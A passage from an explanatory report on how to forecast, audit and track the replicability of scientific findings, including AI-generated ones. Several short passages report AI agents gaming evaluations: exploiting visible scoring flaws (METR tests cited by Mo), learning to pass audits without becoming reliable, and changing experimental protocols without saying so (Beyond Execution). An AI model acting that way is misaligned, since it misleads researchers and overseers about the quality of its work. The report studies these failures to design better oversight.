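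Isager and colleagues mention "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then become widely cited. AI systems that search the whole literature could make these more common, since an agent can base a hypothesis on a paper that nobody has cited for decades. That paper would have had a low replication value until then, so probably nobody would have checked it.

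## Predicting which findings will replicate

A forecast of whether a finding will replicate can cost a few cents. A funder could therefore afford one for every paper, including the thousands that don't justify a $41,000 replication. If the forecasts were accurate, a few well-chosen replications would catch many of the failures.

### How people and machines make forecasts

The simplest method is a survey. Experts read the original study and the plan for repeating it, each gives a probability of success, and the organisers average the answers. Some projects have the experts discuss each study in small groups first.

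In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a particular study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 70 percent should buy when the price is below 70 cents and sell when it is above. These trades move the price, and the organisers read the final price as the group's estimate of that chance.

Early prediction markets forecast replication results fairly well. *Predicting replication outcomes* (Forsell, 2019) reported that traders correctly predicted 75 percent of the results of a large psychology replication project. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects and found a correlation of 0.58 between market prices and outcomes. For surveys of the same people, the correlation was 0.56. Both methods overestimated the replication rate, the markets by 14 percentage points.

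A later test was less encouraging. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each trader $50 to bet on whether classic psychology experiments would replicate. The traders expected 70 percent to replicate, and 57 percent did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, but with only 28 studies the true correlation could be from 0.07 to 0.69.

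Statistical models can forecast replication without any experts. If a study has a p-value of 0.05 and its observed effect is the true one, a repeat with the same sample size has a 50 percent chance of reaching significance. The chance is usually lower, because effects that barely reach significance are usually inflated. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses a field's published test results to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for positive results. For each p-value, it then averages the chance of a successful repeat over all the true effects that could have produced that p-value. In the three fields it covers, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 had only a 10 to 25 percent chance of replicating. In experimental economics, a finding needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80 percent chance.

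Other programs learn from past replications which features of a paper tend to go with success. Language models can forecast a study's results directly from its description, or simulate its participants' answers so that researchers can check whether the effect appears.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50 percent every time is always off by 0.5, so they score 0.5², or 0.25. Picking random numbers between 0 and 1 gives an average score of about 0.33.

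The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* is the share of claims that replicate times the share that don't. It measures how hard the task is and peaks at 0.25, when half the claims replicate. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. *Calibration error* measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual replication rates.

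Suppose 50 of 100 claims replicate, and a forecaster divides the 100 into two equal groups. In the promising group 35 replicate, and in the other 15 do. Each group's rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. If the forecaster gives the groups probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.21. If the forecaster gives them 95 and 5 percent, the calibration error is 0.25², or about 0.06, and the score rises to 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. Both sets of forecasts would still be equally useful to a funder who only wanted to know which claims to test first.

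Vu and Faridani compared their model with prediction markets on 70 studies. The model scored 0.216 and the markets scored 0.220. The model did better in economics and the markets did better in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, so neither is clearly the better predictor. But the model used little more than p-values, while the traders could use everything they knew about the subject.

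### The replicability challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science began the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition for automated forecasts. Teams trained their systems on past replication results and then gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1. For each claim, teams received the text and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores, and only its best set counted.

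| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

For round 1, the organisers used SCORE replications whose results were not yet public. The Center for Open Science (2025) reported that every team beat random numbers but did worse than answering 50 percent for every claim. Claims replicated about half the time whether the systems had scored them high or low.

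The organisers then released the round 1 results as extra training data, and the forecasts improved. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, the median share of correct yes-or-no predictions rose from 51 to 63 percent. The preprint also reports that "nearly all" models beat 0.25 in round 2, so the table shows a perfect record partly because it counts only each team's best entry.

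The claims in round 3 came from a separate project on health behaviour. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, Tyner attributes the systems' weaker performance partly to lower resolution but perhaps more to poor calibration, because the claims they scored highest replicated much less often than those scores implied. Like the overconfident forecaster in the example, the systems could still rank claims. A fifth of the 41 claims is only about eight, so a different result for two or three of them would change the rates in the table considerably.

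The Center for Open Science said after round 2 that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be practical for assessing research.

### SCORE's human and machine forecasts

SCORE had already tried both kinds of forecasts on a much larger scale. One of its teams opened a market in 2019 and told potential traders that such methods had been about 75 percent accurate, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). Another team, repliCATS, used structured group discussions. Together the two teams covered 3,000 papers.

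*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked these forecasts against 37 replications. The market was right 73 percent of the time and the discussion groups 68 percent, a difference of about two studies. Either method would have rated a randomly chosen claim that replicated above a randomly chosen one that didn't about 76 percent of the time. With only 37 replications, the market's true accuracy could be from about 57 to 85 percent. However, The New York Times reports that SCORE's experts were also right about three quarters of the time in a larger set of 132.

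SCORE's automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, describe three systems that could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. The developers had designed them to predict the experts' judgements, which were usually right, so a system that did this well should have had some success.

In one of these approaches, software agents trade with one another. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 test of such a market on 30 claims from SCORE. The agents predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. When human researchers joined the trading, the combined market predicted 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly. It had smaller average errors than the agents alone in four of six fields, but five claims per field are too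 few to show that people helped.

### Forecasts from language models

Current language models may do better than these systems, some of which are years old. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though they overestimated the size of the effects.

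In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave newer models the plans for economics studies and asked them to forecast the results without internet access. To keep the answers out of the training data, Vivalt used only papers released after each model's training ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. The models were also fairly good at judging when their forecasts were likely to be wrong.

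These were forecasts of new results, not of replications. But a model that can predict an effect from a study's plan could also help flag published effects that look too large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with simulated participants, but tested it on only 14 studies, too few to show how well it works.

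Predictions have been much less accurate in the natural sciences. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked models and human experts to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and the experts about 20 percent. Many questions asked for a number or an explanation, so guessing would not have scored 50 percent. The experts were better than the models at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they were.

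Sehwag and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, such as GPT-5.2, so newer models may do better. But the even older GPT-5.1 also beat the simple benchmarks in Vivalt's study, so the difference between the two studies probably reflects their fields and questions as well as the models.

### What this accuracy is worth

Suppose that 50 of 100 claims would fail to replicate, and a funder can afford 20 replications. Testing 20 claims at random would find about 10 failures, and choosing them with perfect forecasts would find 20. Testing the 20 with the worst ratings would find 13 or 14, based on the failure rates from rounds 2 and 3 of the challenge.

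The funder would need 26 to 28 replications to find 13 or 14 failures if it chose claims at random. The ranking therefore saves six to eight replications, or roughly $250,000 to $330,000 at SCORE's average cost. That is a good return on forecasts that cost almost nothing, but 36 or 37 failures would remain among the 80 untested claims. Treating the 20 highest-rated claims as safe would also be risky, since four to eight of them would fail.

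A ranking could help more if AI filled a field with weak findings. Suppose only 14 of the 100 claims would replicate. A random 20 would include about three of those, while the 20 highest-rated would include about six if forecasts shifted the odds as much as they did in round 2.

The ranking also does not account for how much depends on each claim. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, tests whether a market can help choose which studies to replicate.

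### Findings unlike the training data

Nobody knows whether forecasts would be this accurate for AI-generated laboratory findings. Chakravorti and colleagues trained their agents on 402 replications, of which 351 were in psychology or economics and four were in health. The agents also used information about each paper's authors, journal and funding, which may be little help in judging a claim that an AI system has just produced.

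Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University and colleagues built a model that predicts from a paper's text whether its findings will replicate. It was right 65 to 78 percent of the time, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *An Existential Crisis for Science*. They trained it on 388 papers and used it to rate the replicability of more than 14,000 others in psychology. Critics objected in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* that many of those papers came from journals and subfields very different from those in the training data. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data and showed that the model's ratings were correlated with writing style. If AI makes all papers read alike, style will be an even poorer guide to which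 ones are sound.

Vu and Faridani's approach might adapt more easily, because fitting it requires only the test results of the original studies. Researchers could fit it to several hundred AI-generated findings before anyone had replicated them. They could not simply reuse the numbers from economics, since the base rate may differ. They would also need some replications to check the new forecasts.

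### Gaming the predictor

Once forecasts affect funding or publication, authors have a reason to aim for a good forecast instead of a sound finding. AI Snake Oil warns that authors could easily change the wording that a text-based model relies on. Uzzi suggested that scientists run their own papers through his model and go back over their work if it gave them a low score. A careless author could use the same tool to rewrite the paper until the score improved, and an AI agent could try hundreds of versions in an evening.

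Some features are harder to fake than wording. Nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 would barely change Vu and Faridani's forecast, and raising the forecast to 80 percent would take an extremely small p-value. An author could still invent the data, or have an agent run thousands of analyses and report only the most impressive one. Honest authors might also change their research practices to suit a model, which may not help. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) caution in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* that such changes could have unknown effects, because their model finds correlations, not causes.

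### Why a forecast can't replace a test

A forecast summarises existing evidence. Vu and Faridani estimate that an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16 percent chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size would lower that chance to 2 percent, and a failed one would raise it to 21 percent. Their replication forecast is based on the same p-value, so it leaves the chance at 16 percent. Experts may know about other relevant studies, but their forecasts don't add new observations either.

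Replacing replications with forecasts would also stop the supply of results needed to train and check the forecasters. If a new AI system made a different kind of error, the forecasts could become less accurate without anyone noticing.

Vivalt instead takes accurate forecasts as a reason to ask what economists gain from studies that only slightly change what a model would have predicted. They may gain very little from many routine studies. But in Vivalt's data, a few papers with unexpected results accounted for much of the models' error, and the forecasts alone could not have revealed what those papers found.

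## Spot checks and sampled audits

A *sampled audit* is a detailed check of findings chosen at random from a larger body. It would give forecasters new replication results and, unlike a priority list, show how reliable a field is overall.

A funder or journal might want an audit to estimate how many findings are wrong, to catch particular errors, or to make researchers more careful. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, suggested random audits in 1988. Mervis writes in *Random Audits Of Raw Data?* that Rennie doubted fraud was very common and thought the first step was to collect data on it.

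### How many checks a sample needs

Suppose a share f of a field's findings is wrong. A finding chosen at random is right with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n random checks meet at least one error is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of findings are wrong, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. For the same chance, it takes 299 checks if 1 percent are wrong and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. If 59 checks turn up no errors, researchers can be fairly confident that the field's error rate is below 5 percent, but not that it is below 1 percent.

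Estimating the rate takes more checks. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

which is widest when half the findings are wrong. An estimate within five percentage points then takes about 385 checks, and one within a single point takes about 9,600.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the pool. To get within five points, auditors would need about 370 checks for a pool of 10,000 findings and 385 for a pool of ten million. AI systems could therefore multiply a field's output a thousandfold while barely increasing the size of the audit. An audit of this size would cost about $15.8 million at SCORE's average cost per check.

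Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors. If 500 of 10,000 findings are wrong, auditors who check 59 at random will find about three of the errors and miss about 497. They would have to check half the findings to find half the errors.

The sample also has to stay random. If expensive cases drop out, as many did from SCORE, the audit's results will apply mainly to the cheaper ones.

### When the check is wrong

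The formulas assume that every check gives the right answer, but replications can be wrong. Suppose each replication has 80 percent power, and a false finding passes 2.5 percent of the time. In a sample of 59 findings with an error rate of 5 percent, about three false findings will fail, but so will about 11 of the 56 true ones. If all 14 were tested again, about five would fail again, of which roughly three would be false.

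Auditors can correct the overall rate for these mistakes. In this example, 24 percent of replications fail even though only 5 percent of the findings are false. The correction is

f = (failure rate − 0.2) / (0.975 − 0.2)

Correcting for statistical power makes the estimate less precise. Even with 385 replications, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the audit could hardly distinguish a field with almost no false findings from one where a tenth are false. The correction also depends on knowing the power. If the true power were 70 percent, a third of the replications would fail, and the same formula would put the error rate at 17 percent.

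McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, point out that whatever makes original findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable. A field that runs small, noisy studies will probably run small, noisy replications too, unless someone pays for better ones.

Other kinds of check also miss errors. If reading a paper closely exposes only a quarter of the false findings, an audit needs 239 checks, not 59, for a 95 percent chance of exposing one. Auditors can measure how much they miss by testing themselves on known errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does this for AI auditors by planting faults in datasets. To test audits of scientific code, it uses 81 defective and 150 correct pieces of AI-written code, classified by numerical tests that scientists wrote. The model that wrote the code and an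 auditor built on another company's model each read every piece eight times. If the model that wrote the code misses more defects, models may be overlooking their own mistakes.

### Sampling by stakes and by source

In *stratified sampling*, auditors sort the findings into groups and sample at random within each. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* used this method to check whether authors share their data. The researchers drew 20 papers from each year from 2009 to 2014. For 2015, they drew 20 from before a major policy change and 20 from after it. A simple random sample of 160 papers might have included too few recent ones to show whether the policy made a difference.

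The same method lets auditors check high-stakes findings more often. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 findings could affect the treatment of patients. Auditors check 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000, and find 10 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw error rate is 14 out of 200, or 7 percent, but this gives the high-stakes findings too much weight. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the 10,000 findings gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.6 percent.

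Auditors can also look for warning signs. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study of an antibiotic, used statistical tests to find clinics that might be inventing patients. The warning signs were enrolling many patients very quickly, or reporting suspiciously few side effects and few gaps in the data.

When auditors group findings by source, a few failed checks can lead them to many more errors. Suppose 20 AI pipelines, each a fixed combination of model, instructions and software, produced 500 findings apiece, and a fault in one pipeline made all its findings wrong. Three accurate checks per pipeline, 60 in all, would find three errors, all from the faulty pipeline. Reviewing the rest of that pipeline's findings would uncover the other 497. If the 500 errors were instead spread evenly across the pipelines, the audit would still find about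 three, but they would not show where the rest were.

Universities already respond to fraud by people by reviewing the researcher's other work. In 2011, three PhD students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands concluded that the psychologist Diederik Stapel had published fraudulent results. Three committees then examined each of his publications, going back at least 15 years (Sijtsma, 2026, *Lessons from the Past and Current Integrity Challenges*). The fraud involved more than 90 articles and book chapters. At Leiden University, investigators examined 53 publications by one researcher and found manipulated data in 15, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Psychologist from Leiden tampered with data in 15 publications*. Most of that researcher's papers showed no sign of manipulation, so one failure is a reason to review a source's other work but not to discard it all unread.

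Imperfect checks can set off too many of these reviews. If each replication has 80 percent power, a pipeline that makes no errors still has a 49 percent chance of failing at least one of three checks, so about nine of the 19 sound pipelines would face a full review. Requiring two failures out of three would cut that to about two and would still almost always catch the broken pipeline. It would usually miss a pipeline with an error rate of 10 percent, though, since even three perfect checks would find nothing wrong 73 percent of the time.

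Shared errors can also make an audit look more precise than it is. Suppose auditors want to know how reliable AI pipelines are in general, and check 77 findings from each of five. If errors within a pipeline have a correlation of 0.2, those 385 checks provide only as much information as about 24 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 20 points instead of five. Checking more pipelines, with fewer findings from each, would help. But auditors can't tell from any sample of current output how the next version of a model will behave.

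### A simulated contest between laboratories

The best-known case for audits as a deterrent builds on Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*. They simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Nobody cheats, but laboratories differ in *effort*, e, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives and slower work. In each cycle, a laboratory starts a new test with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). One hypothesis in ten is true, and every laboratory has a power, W, of 0.8. Its chance of a false positive when a hypothesis is false is

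α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

All the laboratories start with an effort of 75, which gives them an α of 5 percent. A laboratory with an effort of 1 has an α of 67 percent.

Laboratories are rewarded only for positive results. At an effort of 75, a laboratory starts a test in 62.5 percent of cycles and gets a positive result from 12.5 percent of its tests. At an effort of 1, it starts a test in every cycle and gets a positive result 68 percent of the time, so it collects nearly nine times as many rewards. After each cycle, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new one that inherits its effort, occasionally with a small random change, so careless laboratories replace careful ones over many generations.

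Smaldino and McElreath tried using replications to stop laboratories' effort from falling in their model. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that result. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, because some careless laboratories avoided the penalty and produced the most new laboratories.

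*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent attempt to rebuild Smaldino and McElreath's model from its written description. The attempt exposed a coding error in a version where laboratories could evolve to do more or fewer replications. In the corrected version, nearly all research became replication for a while, but effort still collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction the same year. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that code review alone would have caught the error, so auditors who only read code may miss similar errors.

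### Adding random audits

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added audits to this contest. At regular intervals, auditors randomly pick one laboratory with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. They examine its whole record and close it if its false positive rate is in the worst third. If it survives, it raises its effort by 5 points, and so do its "parent" and "children", which are assumed to fear being next.

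Without audits, only 0.2 percent of simulations avoided the collapse. When auditors examined 1.35 percent of papers, 71.4 percent avoided it, and with 1.94 percent of papers, 95 percent did. Barnett and colleagues then varied the assumptions behind the 1.35 percent audit:

| Change to the simulation | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Auditors close no laboratories | 90.0% |
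| Effort rises by 1 point after an audit, not 5 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points | 9.3% |
| Parents and children don't respond | 5.3% |
| Nobody responds | 0.4% |
| Laboratories start with an effort of 50, not 75 | 0% |

The audits work almost entirely because the simulation's rules make laboratories more careful afterwards. The simulation therefore assumes that audits deter carelessness and calculates the consequences. Too large an improvement backfires, since very careful laboratories publish less and are outcompeted. The last row is a serious problem for the proposal, because the audits never prevented the collapse even though an effort of 50 makes the initial false positive rate only 7 percent. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real research may already be in such a state and might need far more audits.

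The study's other well-known result, a fall in false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, comes from a separate simulation with a quarter as many audits as the 1.94 percent version. In this simulation, the auditors could not tell which findings were false, so they looked for visible mistakes, such as a contaminated cell line. A quarter of the false positive papers contained such mistakes. Results ranged from 4.2 to 34.9 false positives per 100 papers with audits and from 12.3 to 41.5 without.

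"Papers" in these figures must include tests that found nothing, because under the model's rules at least 30 percent of positive results are false even at full effort. Every 100 tests also produce about eight true positives, so the false share of positive results falls from about 79 to about 61 percent. This is an improvement, but most positive results are still false.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94 percent of papers would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for NIH-funded research. Their assumptions seem to imply a tenth of that. If an auditor earning $105,000 a year can assess ten papers in a month, auditing 1,824 papers would cost about $1.6 million, but the published total allows a month for each paper. Both figures are far below the $75 million needed for the same number of replications at SCORE's average cost, because the auditors would not repeat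 any experiments.

In a blog post, Barnett compares the idea to random breath tests, which have greatly reduced deaths from drink-driving. A reader, Peter van den Besselaar, replied that there is little evidence that researchers are trading quality for quantity. He cited a study that found no rise in individual publication rates over a century. That finding is hard to reconcile with the model, in which laboratories publish many more positive results as they become careless.

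### Who an audit can deter

Mo argues that AI agents have no careers or reputations to lose, and that their explanations may not reflect how they reached a result. If so, the threat of an audit can't deter them as it might deter a person. Developers can still use audit results to retrain a model, correcting a fault in all its later work at once. But the model may learn to pass the audit without becoming more reliable. Mo cites tests by METR in which agents exploited scoring flaws 43 times as often when they could see how the scoring worked. Auditors therefore have good reason to vary their checks and keep the details private.

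Audits can still deter the people and companies that run AI systems, and those who publish in bulk are the least likely to escape them. If auditors check 2 percent of papers at random, an author with five papers has about a 10 percent chance of an audit, while someone with 500 papers is almost certain to face one. But the chance of being caught on any one paper is small, so the penalty must be large. Suppose a careless paper brings its author $1,000, and audits expose 80 percent of the careless papers they check. The penalty for each exposed paper then has to exceed $62,500 to make carelessness unprofitable. An established laboratory might lose that much in grants, but a paper mill might lose nothing because the papers carry its customers' names.

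In July 2015, China's drug regulator told companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending drug applications and allowed them to withdraw any with problems. If a company kept an application in and inspectors found that its data were not authentic, the regulator would refuse all of that company's applications for three years, according to *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion of the clinical research coordinator's service fee*. This gave companies a reason to act on problems that only they knew about. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* counts the campaign among several measures that helped to clear a backlog of 22,000 applications by the end of 2017. The regulator also hired more reviewers and simplified its procedures, so the threat may account for only part of the reduction.

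### What real audits have found

Clinical trials have the longest record of routine inspection. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) examined 2,836 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2017 and 2023 in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*. Inspectors check whether a trial followed its protocol and kept proper records. They found nothing that called for action in 81.2 percent of inspections. In 18.5 percent they found problems that the FDA left to the trial's staff to correct, and nine inspections (0.3 percent) led to official action.

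The FDA chooses sites by risk and usually announces its visits, so these are not error rates for trials in general. The study also leaves out inspections that follow a complaint, which produce most of the official actions. In the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, which cover a wider range of inspections, 15 of 609 visits to clinical investigators (2.5 percent) led to official action.

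The share of routine FDA inspections with written objections fell from 23.5 percent in 2017 to 10.4 percent in 2023. McGuire and colleagues suggest that electronic records may have helped staff correct mistakes sooner. The pandemic also changed which sites the FDA visited, so the trend is weak evidence that inspections improved trials.

Random audits of ordinary research are rarer. Since 2012, a committee at Tilburg's school of social and behavioural sciences has picked 20 of the school's roughly 500 articles a year and checked how the authors stored their data and reported their methods. A sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one article with a problem that affects 5 percent of articles, but it can estimate a rate near 50 percent only to within about 21 percentage points. Sijtsma, who became dean after Stapel's dismissal, says the audits have raised awareness. He also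 says people tend to organise their data storage only when they are audited, whereas a deterrent should lead them to do it beforehand.

Lau, Lee and Ali (2021), in *Effectiveness of data auditing as a tool to reinforce good research data*, surveyed 25 laboratory heads and 31 other researchers at a medical school in Singapore before and after random audits of their data management. Afterwards, the heads rated their own compliance more highly, and both groups said they were more likely to deposit all their data in the school's archive. But the amount they deposited did not measurably change. That comparison covered only five audited and five unaudited laboratories over 16 weeks, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

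At a hospital in São Paulo, 11 of 15 audits in one year found problems, according to the *Proceedings from the V Brazilian Meeting on Research Integrity*. Like the audits in Tilburg and Singapore, these examined how people conducted and recorded research. Barnett's simulation predicts that audits reduce the number of false findings, but none of the three programmes measured whether they did.

### Three tiers of review

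Mo proposes combining sampling with other checks. Software would check all AI-generated work for inconsistencies and basic statistical errors. People would then examine a random sample and anything that looked suspicious, and review high-stakes claims in full. Agents would also have to stop for human review at set points, such as when they moved from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, used up a computing budget or produced an unexpected result.

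*Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 tasks in which AI agents tried to reproduce published research. The most common failure was not fully carrying out the experiment, followed by changing the protocol without saying so. An automated check that tests only whether the program ran without crashing would miss both.

More thorough AI auditors can examine every paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes AI agents that reanalysed roughly 300 finance papers while other agents audited their work. In the first round, one auditor found errors that made the estimates unreliable in the reanalyses of 49 papers, and the system had to fix all of these errors. After the last round, 108 serious findings remained in 69 papers, and 14 of these findings could change an estimate. These counts exclude anything the auditors missed, which people could estimate only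 by checking a random sample of the work the auditors had passed.

A random sample can also reveal an error that many findings share. Mo imagines a laboratory with 10,000 AI-suggested compounds, of which 1 percent look promising only because of a quirk in the data. A random sample of 299 would probably include about three of these, enough for a chemist to notice the quirk and search for it in the other 9,701. Reviewers should count the cases they picked at random separately from those they picked because they looked suspicious, or they will overestimate the error rate.

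Mo would also relax oversight of agents that have done well in a particular field. But even after 59 checks without an error, an agent's true error rate could be nearly 5 percent. Developers can update a model without telling its users, and the agent's earlier record may then no longer apply. Mo's system also needs detailed logs of what agents do, which well-funded institutions can afford more easily than small laboratories.

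### Firms that audit science

*Scientific Auditing Firms* (Sarma, 2016) proposes independent organisations that would audit the literature full time and do no research of their own. Scientists with broad training would analyse citations and text to find "linchpin" results in fields they don't know well. Specialists would then replicate each result, test it by other methods or review the evidence for it.

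Sarma calls these audits random, but a firm that chooses linchpins is selecting them by importance, so it would need a separate random sample to estimate an error rate. Sarma also suggests that the firms could sell technical advice to universities and industry, which would give them a financial reason to go easy on their clients.

Ireland has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2014 its main research funder hired consulting firms to inspect laboratory notes and check how the institutions it supported were preventing misconduct, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Outsiders may be better suited to this than academics. *Addressing researcher fraud* warns that most academics have no experience of a proper audit and would probably do something closer to a peer review, paying less attention to documents. It also notes that an audit usually comes too late to correct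 the study.

Sarma would start with a cheap trial in which one or two scientists try to identify important results in unfamiliar fields, without replicating any of them. Barnett and colleagues suggest piloting real audits of five to ten recently funded laboratories. Their pilot would show what an audit costs and how laboratories react to being chosen, though the sample would be far too small to estimate an error rate.

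## How unchecked findings spread through later work

An audit of a few hundred findings can estimate a field's error rate, but it leaves nearly all of the field's findings unchecked. Later researchers may ignore an unchecked finding, use it with caution or treat it as established.

A false finding that everyone ignores wastes the work that went into it but does little further harm. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* classes such findings as irrelevant and uses the phrase "reign of error" for false findings that a field accepts. Ignoring a true finding is also wasteful, because nobody benefits from it. Many papers are nearly ignored. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40 percent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, and only 1.3 percent receive more than 50.

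Suppose a laboratory reads that vorinostat reduces scarring in organoids, and the finding is false. Repeating the organoid test first would take a month or two, but a laboratory that treats the finding as established goes straight to mice and may lose a year or more. If the mouse experiment fails, the laboratory may attribute the failure to the mice rather than to the original finding. If it succeeds by chance, other laboratories have another reason to believe the original claim.

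Researchers often rely on findings that nobody has replicated. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited clinical studies.

### Conclusions that need several findings to be true

A conclusion that depends on several findings is less reliable than any one of them. If it needs five independent premises, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With ten such premises, it is 35 percent. An author who looks at the premises one by one may see nothing alarming, because each is probably true. If each premise had only an even chance of being true, five would all be true about 3 percent of the time.

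This calculation can overstate the risk. Premises that come from the same dataset may be all true or all false, in which case the chance that all five hold could be as high as 90 percent. Some conclusions can also hold even if one premise is false. If any four of the five premises are enough to support the conclusion, the chance that it is supported rises from 59 to 92 percent.

Later work may also test the premises indirectly. Such tests can strongly support a set of findings, but they help little in locating an error. Suppose an experiment has an 80 percent chance of success if all five premises are true and a 5 percent chance if any is false. A success raises the chance that all five are true from 59 to 96 percent, and the chance that any particular one is true from 90 to 99 percent. A failure lowers the chance for all five to 23 percent, but each premise is still 81 percent likely to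 be true, because the failure doesn't show which one, if any, is false.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from research on RNA interference, which cells use to silence genes. One group claimed that an enzyme called Dicer starts the process by cutting RNA into short pieces. No single experiment could test the whole claim, so many laboratories tested parts of it in yeast, plants, mice and human cells. If Dicer did not cut RNA, much of that work should have failed.

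Later work protects against a false finding only if its results depend on whether the finding is true. A review article that repeats a finding doesn't test it, and neither does a new hypothesis that cites it.

### How repeated tests can establish a false claim

Even direct tests can mislead readers if journals publish only some of the results. In a model by Nissen and colleagues, laboratories repeatedly test one claim, and journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers start undecided and update their belief after each paper as if every result had been published. Once their belief in the claim rises above a threshold, such as 99.9 percent, the field accepts it as fact and testing stops. Testing also stops if their belief falls below a matching lower threshold, in which case the field rejects the claim.

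Suppose each test has a power of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. A positive result then multiplies the odds that readers give the claim by 0.6/0.05, or 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, which cuts them by a factor of about 2.4. If laboratories test a false claim 100 times, they should get about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. What readers conclude depends on how many of the 95 they see:

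| Negative results published | Positive papers | Negative papers | Odds that readers give the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95 | Overwhelmingly against |
| 20% | 5 | 19 | 55 to 1 against |
| 10% | 5 | About 10 | 44 to 1 in favour |

If negative results are less than about 15 percent as likely as positive ones to be published, the average new paper makes readers more confident in a false claim, so further testing makes matters worse. In the full model, with these error rates and the 99.9 percent threshold, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim will probably become accepted unless that figure is at least 20 percent. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't necessarily help, because the extra evidence has the same bias.

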